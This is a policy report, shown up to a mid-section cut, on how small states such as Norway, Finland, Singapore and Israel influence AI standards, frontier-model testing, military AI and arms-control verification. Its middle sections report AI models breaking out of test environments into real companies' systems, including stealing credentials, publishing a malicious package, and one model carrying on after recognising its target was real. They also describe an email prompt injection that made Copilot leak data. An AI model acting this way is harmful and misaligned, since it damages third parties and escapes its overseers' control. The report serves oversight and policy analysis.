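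Norway had no vote on the EU AI Act, but its experts can help write the standards that decide what "accurate" or "secure" will mean in practice under the Act. Norway's national body is a full member of CEN and CENELEC, and in May 2025 it hosted a JTC 21 meeting in Stavanger that drew more than 300 experts from 24 countries, according to CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* (2025). Iceland has the same right to take part but far fewer people to send.

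Norway's certifiers also have an advantage over Swiss ones. DNV's Norwegian subsidiary is a notified body for medical devices, and its certificates are valid throughout the EU. The subsidiary could do the same work under the AI Act once the Act is part of the EEA Agreement and Norway has approved the subsidiary for this role.

### Influence through the EU, or absorption by it

People who think the Nordic countries gain from this arrangement can point out that a Danish expert who improves one clause of a listed standard affects every company that uses it to sell in the EU. Some of the effect extends to Britain, even though it has left the EU. Its national standards body, BSI, also published the first standard, and BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) recommends it to providers of high-risk systems.

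The opposite view is that Nordic preferences are lost during the standards process. The expert's clause has to get through a working group full of other countries' delegates and company staff, a weighted vote and the Commission's review. CEN and CENELEC members also have to adopt European standards as national standards and withdraw any conflicting national standards, so Sweden could not keep a stricter standard of its own on the same subject.

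In June 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause in the AI Act because the common standards were missing. A year later the EU postponed the Act's high-risk rules, partly for that reason. Larger countries and many companies had also wanted a pause, so the postponement might have happened without Sweden.

The sceptics have the better case on the content of the standards. Nobody has identified a requirement that exists because a Nordic country insisted on it, though the drafts are confidential, so one would be hard to find. Nordic influence on how the standards system runs is easier to see, since Denmark administers the committee and Norway has hosted it. The countries' own ideas are clearer in DNV's guide and Datatilsynet's reports, which have no legal force in other countries.

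These roles give the Nordic countries little influence over frontier models. JTC 21's work for the AI Act concerns high-risk systems, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. Instead, it points developers of those models to a voluntary code of practice. The code brings no presumption of conformity, and the Danish secretariat has no role in it.

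## The Norwegian and Finnish call for control of frontier AI

Work on European standards gives the Nordic countries little influence over frontier models. On 21 September 2026, as the UN General Assembly's high-level week opened, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, sought more direct influence by publishing a short appeal with 20 other leaders. The appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), contains requests to AI companies, governments and UN members.

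The leaders wrote that AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. In July, Anthropic and OpenAI had both said that their models had acted on their own, and on 16 September OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour. *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026) reports that the heads of several leading AI companies had also called for slower development. Støre said that development should go at a pace that keeps the technology under control, but the appeal does not call for a pause or a limit on training.

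### What the leaders asked for

The leaders want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. Three years before their call, 27 governments at the Bletchley summit had agreed on testing models before and after deployment, as Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) reported. The Norwegian and Finnish leaders add that qualified evaluators should have "sufficient access to assess risks". This condition is useful because a tester can truthfully claim to have evaluated a model after only two days of access. But the leaders did not say how much access is sufficient, whether it includes a model's internals, or who decides which evaluators are qualified.

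The word "mandatory" is also unclear in a request to companies. A company can require its staff to run tests and later drop the rule, but only a government can make the tests compulsory for the company itself. *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), an AFP report in The Jakarta Post, described the measures as "binding", a word that does not appear in the call.

Tying the tests to deployment leaves another gap. Some of the behaviour that alarmed the leaders happened while developers were still testing their systems. A company could also use a powerful model internally for months without deploying it to customers.

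The requests to governments and regional organisations are broader. The leaders asked them to develop and coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and "ensure" that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. That last request would cost the most, and the leaders did not say where the money would come from. Kenya's president signed the call, but without more computing power and engineers, Kenya would still depend on partners such as Singapore to run large tests.

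Finally, the leaders asked UN member states to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability that calls for a response, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The phrase "explore creating" would let states consider the idea for years and then drop it. In the announcement, Tasavallan presidentti's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), Stubb went further and encouraged UN members to take action to create such bodies.

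The institution could convene states only if somebody told it that a model had crossed a threshold. It would therefore depend on the access and incident reports requested elsewhere in the call. "Enable verification" could mean inspecting data centres, or merely publishing methods for others to use. The call sets no limits for anyone to keep, so it is also unclear what the institution would verify. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK's summary described a body that would summon states that cross the limits. The English text is milder, since states would meet whenever a threshold is crossed, regardless of who crossed it.

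The signatories "welcome" recent initiatives and "call for" action, but do not promise to do anything themselves. Denmark's government, for example, could sign and change none of its policies without breaking a commitment.

### Who signed

The 22 signatories come from 20 countries and the European Commission, with two from Finland. Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed through their foreign ministers. Among the small states considered here, Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland and Singapore signed, while Sweden, Switzerland and Israel did not. Five of the ten members of the international testing network signed: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU, through the Commission.

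The governments with the most power over frontier models were missing from the call. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, listed the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the absent but gave no reasons. Governments' other positions and plans suggest some possible motives. The United States had refused to sign the declaration at the 2025 Paris summit, and China is promoting its own AI organisation. Switzerland was preparing the Geneva summit, and its government prefers minimal international rules. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during Britain's G20 presidency.

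Governments that were absent did not necessarily reject the subject. The United States, Israel and Switzerland had signed the ministerial statement at the Seoul summit in 2024, according to *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a British government release. In it, the signatories recognised that frontier AI could pose severe risks by helping people make chemical or biological weapons.

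The call stayed open to other leaders, and about 30 countries had signed by 2 November, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026). That is still a minority of the governments worried about AI, as 135 leaders raised concerns about it during the UN's high-level week, up from three in 2017 (Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026)).

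### Singapore's incident-reporting pilot

Norway and Finland hosted a virtual follow-up meeting on 28 October, with leaders from 22 countries and the European Commission. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made the most practical proposal, a trial in which countries would share reports of AI incidents.

Wong's model was aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes because a near miss reveals a fault before anyone gets hurt. Singapore's digital minister had drawn the same comparison six weeks earlier (CNA's *AI needs aviation-style safeguards to build trust as adoption grows* (2026)). Wong pointed out that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although the businesses and governments that use the models also see them fail. Existing reporting rules don't cover many of these failures.

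AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) describes how the pilot would work. Interested countries would agree on common incident categories and on what each report should contain. They would then look for a secure way to collect and exchange the reports. After finding out what works, they would consider a wider scheme.

Such a scheme could catch incidents like the one in which an Australian agent removed a stranger from a gym's waitlist. Nobody was hurt, so there might be no duty to report it. But an agent that exploits a weakness in a gym's booking system might do the same in a hospital's. If Australia reported the model, the task, the tools available to the agent and the weakness it used, a Norwegian hospital using the same model could check its own permissions.

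Agreeing on the categories will be difficult. Human and automated graders in the joint tests often disagreed about whether an agent had acted safely, and Singapore's framework for generative AI doesn't define which incidents are serious enough to report. The totals could also mislead, because a country that searches harder for incidents will report more of them.

Wong's scheme would also lack the legal backing that aviation has. Airlines and national investigators work under a treaty and a UN agency, whereas EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) reports that Wong wants participation to be voluntary and to respect security and commercial secrets. A hospital can describe what an agent did, but often only the developer can find out why, and the scheme would not oblige developers to explain.

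Two weeks earlier, several countries had asked Anthropic and OpenAI at a closed-door meeting in Singapore to report more quickly when AI carries out cyberattacks (Ng, 2026, *Countries urge AI giants to report cyber incidents faster*). The two efforts complement each other, since users can report failures that developers never see and developers can investigate the causes.

Wong suggested organising this kind of work through small groups of countries from different regions. After the meeting, Norway and Finland promised talks among experts on making AI safer and more secure. They gave no timetable and did not say that the other countries had accepted the pilot.

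### The Paris declaration

On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration on AI safety and security in Paris. The governments were those of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Singapore, which had signed the September call, did not sign the declaration. The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI, but not Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that Stubb joined the meeting by video.

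The full text of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists the Norwegian and Finnish call among five earlier efforts that prepared the way for it, which is modest evidence of influence. The other four include the promises companies made at Seoul, which the declaration also resembles, so it is impossible to tell how much of it came from the Norwegian and Finnish call.

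| Subject | September call | Paris declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Companies should give evaluators "sufficient access" | Developers "commit" to support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Incident reports | Governments should share reports of serious incidents | Signatories "recognize the value" of common categories and timely sharing |
| Test results | Every region should have access to trusted evaluation | Signatories "agree" to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format |
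| New international institution | UN members should "explore" one | No mention |

The declaration is worded more strongly than the call, and some of those making the commitments build frontier models. Developers committed to disclose the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their models. They also committed to mechanisms for shutting down model operations within their control, including during training and internal use. The shutdown commitment partly closes the gap left by the September wording on deployment, but it does not cover copies that other people have downloaded. The developers only "acknowledge" the danger of people removing safeguards from such copies.

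The promise to support outside evaluators is limited because that support must also be consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". A developer that now gives testers three days with a model could argue that three days is its existing practice. Signatories also committed to comply strictly with safety standards, but only those that national authorities have set or recognised. This second commitment adds nothing in a country whose authorities have not set or recognised any.

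The agreement to publish findings could help buyers most, since governments have mostly not revealed which model got which score in their joint tests. Japan, which took part in those tests, has now promised to publish non-sensitive findings in a comparable form. Buyers will be no better off if its government treats model names as sensitive.

The declaration does not include Wong's pilot, though the signatories saw value in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism for incidents would help. It leaves out the proposed international institution entirely, which is unsurprising, since companies cannot create a UN body and neither the United States nor China signed.

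### Dublin, Bridgetown and Norway's year in the chair

Norway also tried to influence the EU, where it has no vote. At the start of November, it asked the EU to focus on concrete results on AI. On 13 November, European leaders met in Dublin with Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They discussed how Europe could build an AI industry while developing the technology responsibly (Euronews' *EU leaders discuss how to boost Europe's AI industry while tackling risks* (2026)). Those aims can conflict, because strict testing rules for frontier models could slow European companies trying to catch up.

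Ten days later, Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. A Finnish minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded the call by Stubb and Støre, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*. Finland has an obvious interest in claiming that influence, but the summit's wording is close to that of the call.

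The Bridgetown participants had their own priorities. Mottley wanted every country to be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed shared regional pools of the chips that run AI models, which would help put the call's language about every region into practice (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked member states to develop a multilateral framework with independent oversight within a year. He leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)), so someone else will have to hold member states to the deadline.

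Norway will chair Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, and its digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, announced on 6 November that the safety of frontier AI would be the main priority. The plan includes following up the September call, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Six of the eight Nordic and Baltic countries signed the call at its launch. As chair, Norway will have a year of regular meetings in which to persuade the other two, Sweden and Lithuania, to join.

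The group is small, but its members could run Wong's pilot among themselves. They have similar public services and long experience of working together. Norway can also contribute what it learns from Britain's AI Security Institute under their November statement. A trial in eight similar countries would not show whether the reporting categories work in Kenya or Singapore, which is a good reason to include one of them.

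### Making demands of other countries' laboratories

On the day of the launch, an NRK interviewer asked Micaelsen what an appeal changes. He partly conceded the point, then said that Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political means it had, because frontier research was concentrated in a few companies in a few countries. A critic could use the same fact against the call, because the companies that would have to delay a release are in California and China, while the leaders asking for the delay are mostly elsewhere and would lose very little.

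Some signatories' businesses could gain, because mandatory independent evaluation would create work for assurance companies such as Norway's DNV and for the testing firms that Singapore accredits. Nothing suggests that this was the motive, and a country with experienced testers is well placed to explain why testing matters. But American developers may see the proposal as a request to pay foreign inspectors.

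One reply is that people outside the United States and China will also suffer if a frontier model goes wrong. A cyberattack by an AI agent can reach a Finnish hospital as easily as an American one. Guterres argued in Bridgetown that countries exposed to the technology should therefore have a voice in decisions about it (EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026)). This is a good reason to listen to Norway and Finland, but it gives them no way to make a developer comply.

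Norway and Finland might be able to influence AI developers through their buying power. If Norwegian and Finnish hospitals bought an AI assistant together, they could require an independent evaluation of the underlying model, a statement of how much access the evaluators had, and prompt reports of serious failures. A developer that refused would lose the contract. This would require neither a treaty nor US permission. The European Commission has even more power because it can enforce the AI Act against developers that sell in the EU. The signatories therefore have options beyond appealing for control of frontier AI.

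The hospitals would struggle to refuse a purchase, though, if every suitable product ran on a model from the same few companies. At the Copenhagen meeting where Micaelsen announced Norway's plans, the Nordic and Baltic ministers admitted that their region relies too heavily on a few providers of critical digital services. Joint purchasing would help, and the ministers suggested it for cloud connectivity. But purchasing conditions apply only to products on sale. They would not cover a company's strongest model if the company kept it for its own research, and models of that kind are among those the leaders fear most.

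The critics are right about what happens inside the laboratories, and a new institution would indeed achieve little without the United States and China. Their objection is much weaker on standards and incident reports, where the leaders demanded action from governments, including their own. Norway could require its public agencies to record AI failures and near misses, then share the reports with Finland and Singapore, without asking developers for anything.

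## Israel's testing firms and its military AI commitments

Israel did not sign the Norwegian and Finnish call, and it is not a member of the international testing network. Yet Irregular, a security company with offices in Israel and the United States, tests leading American models for dangerous hacking skills before their release. No public agreement gives Singapore or Norway that kind of access. Israel's influence on AI testing may therefore come more from companies than from diplomacy, if a company's success counts as its country's influence. On military AI, the government has to present its own positions, and its conduct in Gaza affects how others receive them.

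### A policy for ministries

Israel has no general AI law. In December 2023 the Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology, working with the justice ministry, published *Israel's Policy on Artificial Intelligence*. It became official policy on 13 December, when the innovation minister, Ofir Akunis, endorsed it, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

The policy guides ministries and places no duties on companies. According to *Israel*, a summary by the law firm Barnea Jaffa Lande, it favors industry-specific rules and following international standards. A banking regulator would deal with a credit model and the health ministry with diagnostic software, each using existing laws and voluntary guidance. This suits a country whose high-tech industry produces 18% of GDP, because a separate Israeli test would add to exporters' costs. But a government that mostly adopts other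 countries' standards has few of its own to offer. Singapore also follows foreign frameworks closely, but it wrote software and guidance that others could use.

Hayadan's *Israel adopts international principles for innovation and responsible use of artificial intelligence* reported that the ministries planned a government knowledge centre on AI, and in 2025 the government created a national AI directorate in the prime minister's office. Neither has taken part in the joint tests that other governments run. A Knesset research summary reports criticism that the national AI programme is too limited to give Israel the kind of influence it gained in cybersecurity through early, concentrated effort. Israel does take part in international work on AI rules and has signed the Council of Europe's AI convention and the Pax Silica declaration.

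### What Irregular measures

Irregular began as Pattern Labs. Holmes reports in *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have hired it to find out how people might misuse their models. Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentions unnamed "expert partners", and Irregular says it was one of them. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) names Pattern Labs. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI's system cards for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 also cite the company's tests. In July 2026 Irregular published assessments of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

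The fullest recent account is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and the matching post, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The company ran three sets of tests on Astra and on the older GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit weaknesses in real software and devices | 34 of 226 solved | 86 of 226 solved |
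| CyScenarioBench | Plan and carry out a long attack, recovering from setbacks | 27% average success | 59% average success |
| Atomic: network attacks | Complete one narrow task | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: vulnerability research | Complete one narrow task | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evasion | Avoid detection | 51% | 52% |

FrontierCyber has no planted weaknesses, so a model may have to discover one that nobody knew about. Astra did this in a widely used database system, a browser and a mobile phone, but for the browser test, the testers had switched off a protective layer that ordinary users have on. Astra failed against every fully hardened target.

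Irregular sorted the FrontierCyber challenges by how hard it expected them to be. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while Sol's success rate rose slightly with predicted difficulty across these three groups. Both models failed all seven challenges in the group it expected to be hardest. Experts' predictions of difficulty are evidently an imperfect guide to which challenges a model can solve.

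OpenAI judged Astra to be its first model at the "Critical" level of hacking ability and strengthened its safeguards. The published evidence includes Irregular's results, but OpenAI also ran many tests of its own, so it might have reached the same decision without Irregular's.

Other Israeli-founded firms have influenced products after release. In June 2025 Aim Security reported that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw. This is clearer evidence of influence than most government tests can provide, although it concerned one product and not a testing method.

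### From a private score to a shared one

A model that solves eight hacking puzzles out of ten may be dangerous or harmless, depending on how hard the puzzles are. Irregular therefore built SOLVE, a system that scores how hard it is to find a weakness and turn it into a working attack. The company used it privately at first, then published it as "version 0.5" and asked for comments. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* describes the score as a structured judgement, not an objective measurement.

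Anthropic adopted SOLVE for its tests of Claude, and SiliconANGLE reported that the British government used it too. Irregular's later post *Introducing SOLVE+* claims that leading laboratories have used SOLVE for 18 months, and extends the scoring from single weaknesses to whole operations.

Irregular needed only a handful of customers to adopt its terms for describing test results, because so few companies build frontier models. No committee voted on the terms, whereas Singapore needs the agreement of dozens of national bodies for its proposed ISO standard. Once two or three frontier developers describe their results in the same terms, a government institute that wants to compare its own findings with theirs has a reason to use those terms too.

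This speed has drawbacks. Other countries have no formal say in how SOLVE weighs difficulty, and outsiders cannot repeat most of the tests, because the challenges are kept private so that developers cannot train their models on them. The companies under test are also the tester's customers, as in Singapore's sandbox. In its Astra post, Irregular thanked OpenAI for its commitment to testing and security, though its findings about the risks were unfavorable.

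### Tests that reached real companies

In summer 2026 the same few customers learned how much they relied on one supplier. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The incident did not involve Irregular, but it prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations, either from Irregular's test environment or while working with it.

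Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was live because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude struggled to reach the simulated target, found the real one, took passwords and other credentials, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. In the third, it scanned some 9,000 targets before breaking into one company's application. The model in the third exercise stopped when it concluded that the target was real, while the model in the first carried on despite recognising that its target was real.

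OpenAI, Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had also broken into outside systems during Irregular's tests. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google was the last to confirm, in September, although Irregular had told the affected developers in late July. The Next Web (2026) called the arrangement a single point of failure in how companies test frontier models.

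Such events are hard to find by sampling. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a reviewer who read 1,000 randomly chosen logs would have had a 4% chance of seeing one. Ordinary alarms are useless because the logs are full of hacking the model is supposed to do. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the name collision to human oversight and promises more monitoring, more manual review and a paper on good practice. Dan Lahav, the chief executive, said in November that the isolation controls had not been set up for the tests and that the company had corrected this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026).

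Security experts criticized Irregular's postmortem for giving no total number of incidents and treating them as one issue. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that a shared cause doesn't make several break-ins a single incident. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," he said in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*.

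Public testers can have similar problems, as Britain's AI Security Institute did that July. It had deliberately allowed internet access, and models took 19 actions outside the permitted area. The institute detected this through its monitoring three days after the test began, and staff contained it within about an hour, as OpenAI (2026) recounts. By contrast, the earliest break-ins from Irregular's environment dated from April, and a customer found them in July. The institute also published the number of events, the models involved and the times of detection, and promised an independent review.

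Irregular kept its customers, and OpenAI said in August that their partnership would continue. A month later OpenAI published the Astra results, noting Irregular's statement that the tests had no public internet access. OpenAI also plans to give outside testers a list of recommended security controls. This is sensible for containment, but it makes the testers less independent because the company they are testing helps decide how they work.

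### The firm and the state

Irregular's testing work is not clearly a form of Israeli influence. The company has staff in Israel, and the founders of two Israeli-led technology companies, Wiz and Eon, have invested in it. But two American funds, Sequoia and Redpoint, led its $80 million funding round, which Irregular (2025) announced from San Francisco, and its main customers are American developers. There is no public sign that the Israeli government commissioned its methods, sees its confidential results or decides which models it tests. Irregular could keep the same role in OpenAI's system cards even if it had no staff in Israel.

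In Singapore, by contrast, a government agency wrote the toolkit, recruits the testing firms and takes its proposals to ISO, so a foreign ministry that wants to discuss testing can contact that agency. After the July incidents, OpenAI said it would bring together national AI institutes, independent evaluators and other laboratories to agree on safer practice. Israel has an evaluator it could send to such a meeting, but it has no institute in the network.

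The state may still benefit indirectly, because people who learn to test frontier models at Irregular could later advise a ministry or staff a national institute. Israel would need far less time than most countries to build such an institute. For now, Israeli companies influence testing, but the government has done little to turn that influence into a position of its own.

### Why armies need tests

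Testing matters even more for military AI, such as software that picks out fighters in drone footage, because a mistake can kill someone and the enemy is trying to cause mistakes.

Before the army uses an AI weapon, lawyers have to decide whether it may. States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, must review new weapons for compliance with international law. Israel has not joined, but it supports legal reviews. The review depends on test results, because a lawyer cannot judge from a manual whether a system tells fighters from civilians. If the developer retrains the software, those results may no longer hold.

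The software must then work in the field. Tests in an open desert reveal little about how it will perform in a crowded city with smoke, and an opponent may change clothes or vehicles to fool it. Even software that scores well can flag more civilians than fighters. If it recognises 95% of fighters and correctly clears 95% of civilians, and it scans 10,000 people of whom 100 are fighters, it will flag 95 fighters and 495 civilians, so about 84% of the people it flags will be civilians.

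An officer is supposed to catch those errors, so the officer's judgment should be tested too. If officers approve nearly everything the software flags, their approval adds little protection. In a good trial, testers would insert known errors and count how many the officers reject when they are tired or have only seconds to decide.

### REAIM and the American declaration

Two sets of non-binding international texts cover military AI. One comes from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. The other is the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023.

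The A Coruña document, REAIM (2026), has the most detail on assurance. It invites states to build testing into military doctrine and purchasing, and to limit each system to the uses it has been tested for. Software approved for spotting tanks would then need new tests before an army used it to spot people. The document also covers legal reviews, training before operational use, audit trails and incident reports. It invites states to consider voluntary steps to build trust, such as sharing their methods of legal review or visiting one another's facilities. It also warns that AI may advance faster than the methods for checking it.

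*A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists 45 endorsers, including Singapore, Switzerland and all five Nordic countries but not Israel, the United States or China. The absence of both great powers is a setback for REAIM, since they were among the more than 60 countries that signed the 2023 call to action, according to South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*.

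Israel chose the US declaration on military AI instead, though not immediately. DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* noted that Israel was not on an early list of supporters and guessed that it was holding back because it was using AI in a war. In a later submission to the United Nations, Israel said that it had endorsed the declaration and had voted for a General Assembly resolution on military AI in December 2024. The submission does not mention REAIM.

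Israel's position is close to that of the REAIM endorsers. It accepts that military AI must comply with international law, that a responsible human chain of command must operate it, and that senior officials should oversee the most consequential uses. It differs mainly in emphasis. Israel's submission has nothing specific on testing, although the American declaration that Israel endorsed calls for rigorous tests. Israel argues that AI can help armies obey the law and that states should not stigmatise it, and it wants the discussion to stay "professional and non-politicized".

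Endorsing REAIM fits the wider effort by Singapore and the Nordic countries to shape testing rules, and it has few drawbacks for them as long as they have no use of AI in combat comparable to Israel's to defend. If Israel signed, it would immediately face questions about its current operations.

### The dispute over targeting in Gaza

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, published an investigation by Yuval Abraham based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender that had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. They said the army approved its wide use after staff checked several hundred of its selections by hand and found about 90% correct. According to the officers, those authorising strikes then often spent around 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that the target was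 a man.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently check that each target meets the requirements of international law and the military's own rules.

If the officers' account is accurate, the army ran a test, and its sample of a few hundred names was large enough to estimate an error rate of about 10% to within a few percentage points. On this account, someone decided that a 10% error rate was acceptable in choosing whom to kill. Across 37,000 names, that rate would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked. The human check meant to catch these errors was, by the same account, too quick to do so. If the military's account is accurate, analysts made the real decision and the 90% figure is weak evidence of who was attacked.

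The military has not published records of how long each check took, what analysts looked at, or how many names they rejected. Such records could show which account is closer to the truth. Most armies would refuse to release them during a war, but without them other governments have to take Israel's assurances on trust, which many are unwilling to do.

Israel's standing has suffered most on the question of human judgment. An Israeli proposal on how officers should supervise targeting software would draw on more experience than almost any other country has, but many governments would read it as a defence of what happened in Gaza. The United States is likely to give it a fairer hearing. The dispute has had no visible effect on Irregular's work for American developers, who are buying technical skill. A government without diplomatic relations with Israel might be less willing to accept a test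 report from a company with offices there, however good the test.

Israel could answer part of the criticism without exposing its intelligence sources. It could publish how its lawyers review AI systems, what error rates they accept for different uses, and how the army checks that its officers reject bad recommendations.

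## Small states in nuclear and chemical weapons verification

Small states have sometimes helped governments check a rival's account of its own weapons. Swedish and Norwegian scientists helped design the monitoring system for a ban on nuclear tests. Norway and Britain rehearsed inspecting the dismantling of a warhead, and laboratories in Finland and Switzerland analyse suspected chemical weapons. This work is the main precedent for the role small states could play in verifying an AI agreement.

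### Sweden's standing group of experts

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They left out underground tests because nobody could yet monitor them well enough. An underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, and a small explosion is easy to miss.

Experts discussed the problem in Geneva from time to time between 1958 and 1973. After the last meeting, two young researchers at Sweden's defence research establishment, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional talks would not produce results. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) recounts that they wanted a permanent group with a clear mandate from governments. Sweden took the idea to the disarmament conference in Geneva in March 1976, and on 22 July the conference created the Group of Scientific Experts.

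Both superpowers took part in the group. Swedes chaired it for all of its 20 years, first Ulf Ericsson and then Dahlman. Frode Ringdal, a Norwegian seismologist, was its scientific secretary, although Norway was only an observer at the conference for almost the whole period. Ringdal compiled papers from rival delegations into joint reports, which gave him more say over the text than the Danish secretariat has over European AI standards.

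The group only had to specify a network of seismic stations, a way to send their data, and centres to process the data. It did not have to decide whether to ban tests or whether anyone was cheating, which probably made it easier for Soviet and American scientists to keep working together when relations were bad.

### Detecting an explosion 4,000 kilometres away

Norway's influence in the group came from NORSAR, a research institute near Oslo that runs a large seismic array. The United States wanted to study Soviet nuclear tests, and Norway's geology was good for recording them. Under a 1968 agreement, the Americans paid for the array and Norwegians built and ran it.

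An array is a set of seismometers spread over an area and connected to one centre. The NORSAR array now has 42 seismometers in seven clusters across 60 kilometres. A wave from the former Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, about 4,000 kilometres away, crosses the array in roughly five seconds, so each instrument records the same signal at a slightly different time. A computer shifts the recordings until the signals line up, then adds them together. With *n* instruments, the signal becomes *n* times as large, but random background noise grows only by a factor of about √*n* because much of it cancels out. In the ideal case, the ratio of signal to noise is about 6.5 times higher with 42 instruments than with one. The shifts that work best also show the direction the wave came from.

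In 1979 NORSAR began experiments with a much smaller array, NORESS, for events within 3,000 kilometres. It could estimate distance as well as direction, because an explosion sends out several kinds of wave that travel at different speeds. If the fastest travels at 8 kilometres a second and a slower one at 3.5, and they arrive 112 seconds apart, the source is about 700 kilometres away. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* (Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna) reports that an early six-instrument version typically placed events within about 30 kilometres of the positions calculated from the whole Nordic network. Finland and Germany later built similar arrays.

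The final version of NORESS had 25 instruments. On 28 December 1988 the Soviet Union tested a device with a yield of about 0.2 kilotons, roughly one seventy-fifth that of the Hiroshima bomb. Ringdal and colleagues know of only two stations outside the Soviet Union that detected and reported it automatically, and both were Norwegian.

The scientists also studied how a government might cheat, for example by setting off a bomb just after a large earthquake so that the earthquake's waves would hide it. In 1979 the waves from a Soviet test of less than one kiloton reached Norway about a minute after those of a large earthquake in Kamchatka. The earthquake drowned out the test at the frequencies seismologists normally used, but NORSAR's staff could see the explosion clearly at higher frequencies.

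NORSAR also helped settle a dispute between the superpowers. In 1974 the two countries had agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, and some Americans believed the Soviet Union was breaking the limit. They judged the size of Soviet tests by the strength of the fastest seismic waves, but the young, active rock under the American test site in Nevada absorbs much more of that energy than the old rock in Kazakhstan. In 1988 the two countries set off explosions of similar size so that each could measure the other's on site. At NORESS, the American explosion had a magnitude of 5.1 and the Soviet one 6.9, which means the Soviet explosion's waves were about 60 times larger in amplitude.

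NORSAR's scientists had been using a slower seismic wave, which the American Otto Nuttli had proposed as a more reliable guide to an explosion's size. Their measurement of the Soviet explosion was consistent with the 150-kiloton limit. Ringdal and two colleagues, all of whom worked at NORSAR, write that the controversy then disappeared. The superpowers' own on-site measurements must also have done much to settle it, but the Norwegian data let both sides reassess tests from earlier years.

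### Three trials before the treaty

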